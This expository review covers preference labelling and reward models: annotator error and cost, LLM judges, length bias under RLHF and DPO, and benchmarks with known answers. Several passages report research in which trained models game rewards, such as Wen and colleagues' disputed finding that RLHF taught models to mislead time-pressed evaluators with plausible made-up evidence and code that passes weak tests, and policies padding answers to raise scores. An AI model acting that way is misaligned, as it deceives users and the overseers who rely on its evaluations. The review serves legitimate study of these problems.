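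In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously or with authority. The researchers then checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The workers missed factual errors overall, especially in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in the models' normal writing, whereas the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

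The researchers used their own checks as the ground truth. They describe these checks as useful but not strictly unbiased, and they knew what they were hoping to find. They also report a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality ratings, but can't tell which causes which, since better answers may sound more assured.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge model answers under a time limit, on tasks with ground truth. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with a model arguing for one of them. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each group judged the answers that one model gave to 250 questions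 before and after RLHF.

The reading task had two versions of RLHF, one using a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on general chat preferences. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task | Judgements in error, before | After | Wrong answers accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
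| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Even before RLHF, the readers' error rate was only slightly below the 50% they would get by flipping a coin. The three-minute time limit explains much of this, since the passages average about 5,000 tokens and take perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. The reference answers also came from human readers, but three to five people answered each question, with no time limit.

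After RLHF, people approved of the model's answers more often (by 6 to 14 percentage points), although the answers were barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to convince people. In the reading task, it made up more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. Some of the resulting programs were wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators weren't making less effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540).

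In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that conclusion. They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed these bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They acknowledge that their evidence is partial because they didn't repeat every experiment, but argue that the bugs alone put the conclusions in doubt.

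So the table is weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does to a model. It is better evidence about how well people judge correctness, because the criticism is about how the second set of answers was produced, which doesn't affect the "before" columns. When time was short, experienced people who earned more for being right still misjudged 31% of programs and over 40% of reading answers.

### Annotators with search engines and language models

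Liu, Zeng and colleagues gave far more help to their annotators, who were cleaning up preference pairs from more than 40 public sources to train the Skywork reward models. Annotators had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code before they judged it. They could also ask language models for advice, but had to make the final decision themselves. For objective questions, a language model first marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and the annotator could see this verdict while reading the answer. This saves a lot of time, but an annotator who is short of time or knowledge may well just adopt the verdict.

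The researchers then relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the original ones.

| Who labelled the pairs | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

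The 93% measures agreement with the project's own labels, not accuracy. People had made those labels with the help of search engines and language models, so a method that also combines people and language models has an advantage. If the original annotators believed a language model's mistake, a method that repeats the mistake scores better than one that corrects it. In the table, adding language models to human work raised agreement by six points on objective pairs but by only one on subjective pairs, which suggests that help matters more when there is something to look up.

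Annotators can agree closely and still make the same errors, even when no language model is involved. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) had two people decide whether pairs of records referred to the same thing. Their agreement was almost perfect (kappa of 0.90). Their combined scores were right for every true match but for only 82.7% of the non-matches when checked against the known answers. A third annotator who made the same errors would have raised confidence in those labels without making them more accurate.

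The performance of reward models trained on the labels is a more independent test of the labels' quality. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same annotators curate three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions. The starting reward model averaged 71.0 across the benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 with pairs curated when the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers. It rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, and to 74.2 with the full protocol, including the search engine and language models.

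Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators could easily be noise. The 3.2-point gain from annotators who checked the answers is much larger than that. A simple "which answer is better?" interface collects unaided judgements, which added almost nothing here. Most of the benefit came from checking the answers, a slow, manual version of what a verifier does.

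### Prices per label

The price per judgement varies by a factor of several hundred, mainly because some correct answers take much more work to find than others. Annotators who already have the correct answer need almost no time. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students checked model answers against ground truth. Each worked for about six hours and received a $75 gift card. Together they made 10,800 annotations, at about six seconds and two cents per annotation.

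| Task | Time per judgement | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an answer with a known one (*Flaw or Artifact?*) | 6 seconds | $0.02 |
| Assorted preference pairs, with tools (Liu, Zeng and colleagues) | 10 seconds to 5 minutes | $0.10 to $0.70 |
| Answer about a long passage (Wen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | $1.50 to $3 |
| Choice between two programs (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues) | 7.8 minutes | about $2 |
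| Correctness of a harder program (Wen and colleagues) | about 9 minutes | $1 to $9 |

These figures don't all measure the same thing. The Skywork figure is an estimate covering both easy and hard pairs, and some of the authors worked on the labels unpaid. Wen and colleagues paid by result, so people earned the top of the pay range only if they were right and, when judging programs, also certain.

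The CodePrefBench figure of $6.10 per pair is an estimate for three developers working 7.8 minutes each at California's minimum wage. Most software developers earn more than that. At a dollar a minute, roughly what Wen and colleagues paid students for a correct and confident verdict on a program, the same 23.4 minutes of work would cost $23.40.

Adding votes improves accuracy, but each extra vote helps less. Suppose each developer picks the correct program 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three developers is right 84% of the time and costs $6.10. Five developers reach 90% for about $10, and seven reach 93% for about $14. But on the security pairs, three quarters of the majority verdicts were ties, so hiring four more generalists would mostly have produced more ties. A security specialist might have seen the difference, but would have charged a higher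 hourly rate.

A label about correctness also costs more than the cost per pair, since only mixed pairs, with one right and one wrong answer, can produce one. If a model is right 90% of the time and 18% of its pairs are mixed, then at $6.10 per pair, each mixed pair costs $6.10 / 0.18, or about $34. The developers in CodePrefBench picked the right program in 75.5% of the correctness pairs. At that rate, a correctly labeled mixed pair costs about $45.

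| Chance that an answer is correct | Mixed pairs | Cost per mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $12 |
| 90% | 18% | $34 |
| 99% | 2% | $308 |

The calculation assumes that annotators spend as long on the other pairs as on mixed ones. It also attributes the whole cost to judging correctness, although annotators' choices on the other pairs still show what people like. The developer can't easily avoid paying for the other pairs by finding the mixed ones first, because a check that can find a mixed pair also shows which answer is correct, so there is no need to pay three people to judge it.

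Quality control raises the cost of annotation. For the part of CodePrefBench that measures developers' taste, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues drew pairs from 309 programming tasks and kept 145 after excluding ties and pairs on which the three annotators conflicted. Hosking and colleagues collected 4,440 annotations to rate 900 texts, nearly five per text, because they wanted several opinions on each and needed duplicates and attention checks.

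Lambert puts a smaller contract with a specialist labelling company at around $500,000, with the data delivered over six weeks. Developers expect to discard more of the early batches, while the instructions are still being revised. Annotators for mathematics and code are in such demand that buyers must book them weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. He doesn't give a price per comparison, but at CodePrefBench's $6.10, $500,000 would buy about 82,000 pairs. If the model is right 90% of the time, fewer than 15,000 of those pairs would contain one correct and one incorrect answer.

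As training changes the policy, the old pairs resemble its current answers less and less, so developers want to keep paying for comparisons of new answers from the current model or a closely related one. Lambert cites Llama 2, for which Meta collected preference data in 14 stages. On tasks with correct answers, each new round becomes more expensive as the policy improves. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 90% between two rounds, the same budget buys about a third as many pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot.

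A developer can save money by collecting fewer labels and making them more carefully. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their starting data barely improved the reward model. A model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. Human annotators checked only a small part of the project's data. Language models and reward models checked the rest, guided by the human labels.

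### Cheaper labels from language models

Language models are much cheaper than human annotators. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues estimate that Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct cost six cents per pair, about a hundredth of what three developers cost. A small model that they had trained to compare programs cost less than a hundredth of a cent per pair. For a policy that is right 90% of the time, the cost per mixed pair (one correct program and one incorrect) is 34 cents with the large model, compared with $34 with the developers.

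Language models used as judges make the same kinds of mistake repeatedly. They favour long answers, and their choices are sensitive to the order in which the answers appear. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) tested how well they predict developers' choices between pieces of code. Taking order into account lowered the accuracy of general-purpose models by 8–24% and that of models fine-tuned as judges by 10–45%. Anyone using a model as a judge can query it twice, with the order reversed the second time, and drop the labels that change. This doubles the price, which is still far below that of human labour.

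Appearances mislead language models too. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues normally removed comments from programs before the models they had trained as judges compared them. When they left the comments in, accuracy on correctness fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one model and from 59.5% to 53.3% for another, although comments don't affect what a program does. They suspect that good-looking comments make faulty code more convincing, much as an assertive tone misled Hosking's crowdworkers.

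They also suspect that models judge their own work too leniently. When Llama-3-8B reviewed its own programs, it rated 27% of them good enough to leave unchanged. The larger Llama-3-70B, reviewing the smaller model's programs, passed only 18%. The difference could reflect favouritism, but it could also reflect a weaker reviewer missing more faults.

If the same model's judgements are used for both the training labels and the test, the test may not reveal that model's mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) gives an example from RewardBench, a popular test of reward models. GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some of RewardBench's harder prompts, which gives an advantage to reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

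One way to catch some of the errors is to judge each pair several times and keep only the unanimous labels. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) did this with three judgements per pair of grammar corrections. Where four human annotators reached a consensus, unanimous labels matched it in 77.4% of cases and split ones in 57.9%. The comparison used only 100 pairs, and the human consensus can be wrong.

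On simpler checks, language models come close to people. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators judged whether sources supported claims made by AI search tools, and agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. On larger samples, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one of them on 90.2% of claims and with the other on 95.0%. Agreement looks lower in open comparisons of answers. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. They preferred the answer that a language model had scored as more correct in only 72% of the other 57, and we can't tell from these figures whether the people or the model were wrong in the rest.

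Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested a reward model trained on data curated entirely by language models. One round of this curation raised the average score by 0.1 points. In a longer comparison over eight rounds, the version without human guidance reached 74.5 and the version with it reached 83.0. However, they couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at this scale, and they consider language models faster and more reliable than their annotators at judging mathematics and code. The 83.0 came from a wide mix of pairs, a quarter of them subjective, so the gap may be smaller for a dataset of only checkable questions.

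Language models judge solutions much better when they don't have to work out the answer themselves. In *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), master's students in scientific and technical subjects, paid €16 an hour, marked solutions to mathematics problems using a reference answer. GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, gave the same marks as the students in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the dataset. Having the correct answer also let the students in *Flaw or Artifact?* work through an answer every six seconds. Once established, a correct answer can be used to check every later attempt at the same question, including attempts by a policy that has since changed.

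## How reward models come to favour longer answers

Appearance influences how both people and language models judge answers, and length is the easiest feature to see. In its 2022 announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI said the model was often too wordy. It attributed this partly to trainers who preferred "longer answers that look more comprehensive" and partly to over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a policy's scores after its answers have stopped improving.

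According to this explanation, the labels slightly favour longer answers, the reward model learns this bias more easily than it learns to recognise correct answers, and the policy then raises its score by writing longer answers.

Annotators' preference for longer answers can be very slight. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured it in two widely used datasets. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of 5%. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of 8%. Models trained on these pairs with DPO still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

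### How much length outweighs an error

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and length:

reward = a · (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) + b · (number of length steps)

If 85% of labels favour a correct answer over an incorrect one of equal length, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a correctness coefficient of a = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73. If 60% of labels favour the longer of two correct answers that differ by 50 words, the length coefficient per 50-word step is b = ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

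These annotators care much more about correctness than about 50 extra words. But correctness adds 1.73 only once, while every further 50 words adds another 0.41.

| How much longer the wrong answer is | Length bonus | Predicted preference for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0 | 15% |
| 50 words | 0.41 | 21% |
| 150 words | 1.22 | 37% |
| 200 words | 1.62 | 47% |
| 250 words | 2.03 | 57% |
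| 400 words | 3.24 | 82% |

When a wrong answer is 250 words longer than a short correct one, the length bonus outweighs the penalty for the error. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the optimal policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.1 would give the wrong one about 19 times as often as the correct one.

A long correct answer would score higher than either, so the reward doesn't favour errors as such, but length is easier to change than accuracy. Adding 50 words to every answer raises the policy's average reward by 0.41 and requires no new knowledge or skill, while making the policy correct on another 10% of questions raises it by 0.17.

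The example assumes that the effect of length on reward is additive and linear. Additive means that extra length earns the same bonus whether the answer is right or wrong. In reality, a longer wrong answer might give annotators more chances to notice the mistake, or it might hide the mistake among plausible details. Linear means that every step in length earns the same bonus. People probably care less about the difference between 500 and 550 words than about the difference between 50 and 100, and eventually they would want the answer to stop. If the bonus stopped growing after four steps, it would never outweigh an error. But when a reward model is trained mostly on short answers, its training data provides little evidence about where the bonus should level off.

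### How much of the reward gain comes from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, showed the effect in real training runs. They trained reward models and policies based on Llama 7B, a small open language model, using three preference datasets. In WebGPT, human annotators compared long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD contains conversations with two replies, both written by a language model but under different instructions. The reply written under the worse instruction, for example to be unhelpful, is automatically labelled as worse.

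Training made the answers longer on all three datasets and raised their rewards. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted the answers by length into groups spanning 20 tokens and compared the average reward before and after training within each group. Because answers in a group have nearly the same length, any gain within it must come from other features.

| | WebGPT | RLCD | Stack |
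|---|---|---|---|
| Labels favouring the longer answer | 55.7% | 63.1% | 59.6% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 59 | 203 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 94 | 257 |
| Share of reward gain from other features | 2.0% | 27.2% | 53.4% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 63% | 58% |
| Win rate with a length-only reward | 56% | 64% | 59% |

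On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, but answers of the same length gained only 0.02. The 2.0% of the gain attributed to features other than length is somewhat uncertain because the trained policy wrote few answers as short as the starting model's, which left little to compare. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong. The answers then averaged 120 tokens, and other features accounted for 15.1% of the gain, leaving about 85% for length. The share for other features may be higher on Stack partly because answer length was capped. Answers there were already close to the cap before training, so the policy had little room to write more.

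The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counted tokens:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The length-based reward is highest when an answer reaches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. The last two rows of the table show how often judges preferred each trained policy's answers to the starting model's. On WebGPT, they did so in 58% of comparisons for the policy trained on the learned reward and 56% for the policy trained on the length-based reward. With 500 test prompts, that difference is well within the noise, so the reward model, which had learned from about 18,000 human comparisons, gave no clear advantage over counting tokens.

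The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's language models, and they may have had a length bias, but they can't have rewarded length alone. When the researchers sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, the answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the WebGPT comparisons. The policy trained on the token-counting reward did better with only 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to write more descriptively to produce longer answers. Training for length may therefore have improved the answers in ways that picking the longest one did not.

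None of these win rates measures correctness, but one of the published WebGPT examples is a question with a correct answer, about which of four mixtures a strong magnet would separate. Before training, the model picked paper cups and plastic cups. Afterwards it correctly picked iron nails and aluminium nails, then continued for about 160 words, most of which don't explain why the answer is right and none of which mention that magnets attract iron but not aluminium.

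### Why a weak preference can dominate the scores

The WebGPT labels favoured longer answers the least, yet the WebGPT reward model had the strongest correlation with length, probably because it learned little else. It predicted only 61.5% of the human choices, compared with 70% for the Stack model and 80% for the RLCD model.

The correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons. Suppose length contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 to the scores, and all other features together contribute 0.6, independently of length. The correlation is then 0.32. If the model learns less about the other features, so that they contribute only 0.2, the correlation rises to 0.71, even though the model rewards length no more than before. Disagreement between annotators can have this effect, because opposite tastes in format or tone partly cancel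 out in the pooled labels, while a slight preference that most annotators share, such as one for longer answers, remains.

Singhal and colleagues looked for the source of the bias by following individual training pairs. They trained each reward model for five passes through the data and recorded how far it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs, the difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the difference was large in either direction, the model had usually given the higher score to the longer answer, whether or not it was the preferred one. The researchers conclude that a small number of easy pairs, in which the longer answer was preferred, may have had a disproportionate influence on training.

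To counter length bias, the researchers balanced the data. They grouped answer pairs by difference in length, then discarded pairs from each group until the longer and shorter answers won equally often.

| Dataset | Correlation with length, before balancing | After | Accuracy, before balancing | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0% | 61.9% |
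| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation and most of the reward model's ability to predict human choices. A model that ignores length should lose some accuracy even if it judges everything else equally well, because always choosing the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the WebGPT labels. Balancing also leaves less data to train on. Even so, the accuracy after balancing, 52.6%, is close to chance, which suggests that the original model had learned little about quality apart from length.

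Stack had a better outcome. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model (148 tokens against 203), and the simulated judges preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, so an unequal number of wins for longer answers can't be the whole cause. (Other corrections change the reward model's training or subtract a length penalty from its score.)

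The direction of the bias depends on what the labels measure. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on labels for harmlessness, its scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3, and training with it didn't lengthen the answers. A short refusal is often the most harmless reply. On the three original datasets, reward models with 13 billion parameters were only slightly more accurate. The study doesn't show whether much larger models or more carefully labelled data would have the same bias.

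### Length growth without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still make answers longer. An answer's score is β times a log ratio, which is a sum with one term per token. If training makes each token 5% more likely and β is 0.1, the score of a 100-token answer rises by 0.49 and that of a 300-token answer by 1.46. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) analyses this objective mathematically, finds a strong correlation between the score and the length of the answers in the data, and argues that this steers training towards verbosity.

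Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters and compared its DPO scores with answer length. Length had little or no correlation with the scores on the original preference pairs, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in scores on answers that the trained policy wrote. A developer who tested the scores only on existing pairs would have seen almost no length bias. The bias appeared when the policy wrote answers much longer than those in the data, which is also where the straight-line assumption in the worked example is least reliable.

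In one run on the dialogue data, the answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. GPT-4's ratings peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer with further training. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's bias towards longer answers and then failed to learn less obvious qualities.

Singhal and colleagues also tried DPO, which lengthened answers on all three of their datasets, though less than training with a reward model did. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 to 164 tokens with DPO, compared with 230 with standard reward-model training.

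### Language models as labellers

Language models used to label preference pairs can favour longer answers more strongly than human annotators would. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative writing prompts. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and contradictory verdicts counted as a draw. It chose the longer answer more often as the difference in length grew, and almost always when the difference was large.

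Those longer answers may have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's choices in Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but often disagreed with people who had chosen the shorter one. Their bias score measures this difference, with zero meaning that the model agrees equally often in both cases. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. People in this dataset already tended to prefer longer answers, and GPT-4 preferred them even more strongly.

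Repetition is a cleaner test of length bias because it adds length without adding information. Saito and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zheng and others, who repeated some of the items in lists, such as lists of round fruit. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the repetitive list above the original more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time. GPT-4 evidently recognised crude padding even though it favoured longer answers in general.

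For tasks with correct answers, the most direct evidence comes from a 2024 study by Chiang and Lee, summarised in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026). Chiang and Lee used arithmetic questions that already contained the answer, so no calculation was needed. GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers even when the long answer was wrong and the short one was right, the same reversal as in the worked example.

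Similar problems arise when a reward model scores the individual steps of a solution. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how policies exploit faulty rewards, reports that such models give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same.

All the judges in these experiments are old, and newer models may do better.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

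One objection to this evidence is that longer answers often contain more information. A reward model that scores "20 July 1969, 20:17 UTC" above "July 1969" may be responding to the extra precision. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding length may be legitimate for this reason. Borisov and colleagues describe a study in which Hu and others separated the amount of information in an answer from qualities that don't depend on length. They found that longer answers won comparisons mainly because they contained more information.

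A correlation of 0.72 between reward and length would be harmless if the longer answers were better to the same degree. But better quality doesn't explain why repeated list items raised scores, or why GPT-4 chose long wrong answers over short right ones.

Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of information by padding an answer without changing its content and checking whether its score changes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The padding made an older reward model more likely to choose the correct solution over a wrong one, but made several newer models less likely to do so. The developers of the newer models had curated their data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

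### Whether chatbots are still verbose

Borisov and colleagues measured verbosity with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts for which a short reply is enough. The prompts are 126 factual questions with a single stable answer, 118 requests for one line of code, and 60 unclear messages that call for a brief clarifying question. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest reply that was still correct and clear, then counted how many extra characters each model produced. They tested 76 models and variants released up to December 2025. The table shows the median excess for some of them.

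| Model | Extra characters, factual questions | Extra characters, one-line code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM-4.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

Many chatbots were still verbose at the end of 2025, some much more than others. GPT-5 typically added only a word or two to a factual answer, while GLM-4.5 added nearly a thousand characters. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models, was the least verbose on average across all three kinds of prompt. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation between verbosity and release date was only 0.21 among the 57 models with known dates. That explains about 4% of the variation and could easily be due to chance.

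The benchmark doesn't show that reward models caused the extra text. Developers also train chatbots on example answers, and long examples would lead to long answers. Uncertainty may also contribute. Borisov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise, particularly when their uncertainty was high, and the wordier answers were often less accurate.

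YapBench counts characters without checking whether the replies are correct, because its questions are easy. The extra text can still contain errors. Asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly answered Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto has a larger diameter than Mercury, even though it gave Pluto's as 2,377 km. If each added claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with ten of them has an 18% chance of containing an error.

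## Reward models tested on questions with known answers

When a reward model gives a longer answer to an open-ended question a higher score, it's hard to tell whether the length or something useful in the extra text raised the score. Questions with known answers are easier to study, because a program can check each answer and compare the result with the reward model's score.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a test of this kind called Preference Proxy Evaluations. They took questions from five existing benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, mathematics, short Python programs, and instructions that a program can check. Four language models answered up to 500 questions from each benchmark, 32 times per question. Each benchmark's own verifier marked every answer right or wrong, for example by running unit tests on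 the code.

The researchers dropped questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, since no reward model could do better than a random choice on them. They also dropped most questions that the model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. For each remaining question, they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer from the same model. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the correct answer higher, so guessing gives 50%.

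Some earlier tests made the wrong answer by introducing errors into a correct one, which can leave traces that reveal which answer is wrong. Here the models made the mistakes themselves, and both answers in a pair share one model's style.

### Longer code was usually wrong

Frick and colleagues also tested a rule that always chooses the longer answer. The table compares it with several reward models and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model used as a judge. The last column shows how often each agreed with people's votes, excluding ties, on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models.

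| Method of choosing | Mathematics | Code | Agreement with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 79% | 68% | 67% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 68% | 74% | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 70% | 52% | 62% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 65% | 49% | 59% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 73% | 44% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 86% | 54% | 67% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 50% | 31% | 60% |

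On code, the longer answer was correct in 31% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter one would therefore have scored about 69%, better than every reward model and judge listed except OffsetBias, which was trained on data meant to reduce biases. Several reward models scored close to 50%, and InternLM2-7B scored below 50%.

People's votes favoured longer answers. The length rule agreed with 60% of all votes and 61% of votes on coding questions, about as often as some of the reward models did. The two sets of code answers aren't directly comparable, because Arena users compare different models and often see two programs that both work or both fail. Still, a reward model trained to predict such votes could easily learn to prefer longer answers and so choose the wrong program.

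### Choosing one answer from 32

A reward model can rank most pairs of answers correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Suppose 16 of 32 answers are correct, and a reward model scores one wrong answer highest, followed by the 16 correct answers and then the other 15 wrong ones. Of the 256 pairs that contain one correct and one wrong answer, it ranks 240 correctly, or 94%, but a developer who uses it to pick the best of the 32 answers will get a wrong one.

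Frick and colleagues therefore drew best-of-N curves. For each N from 1 to 32, they took N answers to a question, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and recorded how often it was correct. If a language model is right 30% of the time, a perfect reward model would pick a correct answer 76% of the time when N is 4, and almost always when N is 32. A real reward model's curve falls somewhere below that.

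More samples give the reward model more correct answers to choose from, but also more wrong answers that it might score too highly. On the code questions, picking from more samples often helped at first but eventually made the chosen program less likely to work. The researchers chose 32 samples partly because picking the best of 32 shifts a model's answers about as much as RLHF typically does.

### Which scores predicted human preference after training

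To find out which measurements matter in practice, Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, each reward model's top-scoring answer became the "chosen" one, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. The researchers trained the nine versions on these pairs with DPO, then put them on Chatbot Arena with three unmodified Llama models and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

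The model trained with Athene-RM-70B did best, with a rating of 1216 against 1178 for the starting model. Arena ratings work like chess ratings, so this lead means people would prefer its answers to the starting model's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine trained models scored slightly below the starting model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

A reward model's accuracy at predicting human votes was the best guide to these ratings. Average accuracy on the questions with known answers was also informative, and mathematics was the most informative single subject. Scores on RewardBench, a popular older test, correlated negatively with the ratings among these top reward models. A reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts tended to predict the ratings better than its average score did, perhaps because training exploits weak spots.

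The overall correlation between Preference Proxy Evaluations and the final ratings was 0.77. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures before finding the best ones, and they trained only one starting model, using one method.

A more basic limitation for tasks with correct answers is that the experiment judged the policies by human preference. InternLM2-7B chose the correct program less often than chance, yet the policy trained with it ranked third of the nine. The experiment doesn't show whether that policy wrote better or worse code. When the researchers adjusted the Arena ratings for style, accuracy on human votes predicted the ratings slightly less well, while accuracy on known answers predicted them as well as before. This is some evidence that measuring correctness captures a part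 of quality that depends less on presentation.

### Newer reward models

These scores are from 2024, and reward models have since improved. RewardBench 2, a common current test, covers reasoning, chat and safety. A reward model has to score the right answer above every wrong one. There can be several wrong answers, so random guessing gets well below 50%. When Fein and colleagues ran five reward models on the test, Skywork-Llama-8B, then at the top of the public leaderboard, scored 89.4%. Skywork-Qwen-8B scored 85.4%, AllenAI-Llama-8B 79.8% and the very small Skywork-Qwen-0.6B 69.8%. A 2023 reward model based on DeBERTa, an older kind of language model, scored 26.4%.

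High scores on a general test don't necessarily carry over to a specialist field. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions, on tasks from recalling statutes to predicting sentences and drafting indictments. Every question has a reference answer. Rules or a language model scored the answers, and the researchers kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed about which answer was better. Skywork-Qwen-8B scored 78.1% on these pairs, Skywork-Llama-8B scored 70.9%, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 68.9%, and a Skywork reward model from 2024 scored 67.0%.

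General language models acting as judges did best, led by Claude Opus 4.7 at 86.9% and GPT-5.5 at 83.7%. Differences near the top may not mean much, because when the researchers had people rejudge a small sample of the pairs, agreement was only about 80%. The better answers were a third longer on average, so a preference for length would raise a judge's score on this benchmark, though it would have lowered the score on the 2024 code questions.

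Showing the judge the reference answer helped a great deal. Claude Opus 4.7's score rose to 91.8%, and GPT-5.2's rose from 80.5% to 88.7%. On decision tasks, such as predicting a sentence, GPT-5.2's score rose from 78.9% to 93.9%. On drafting tasks, where many documents could be acceptable, the reference slightly lowered two of the five judges' scores.

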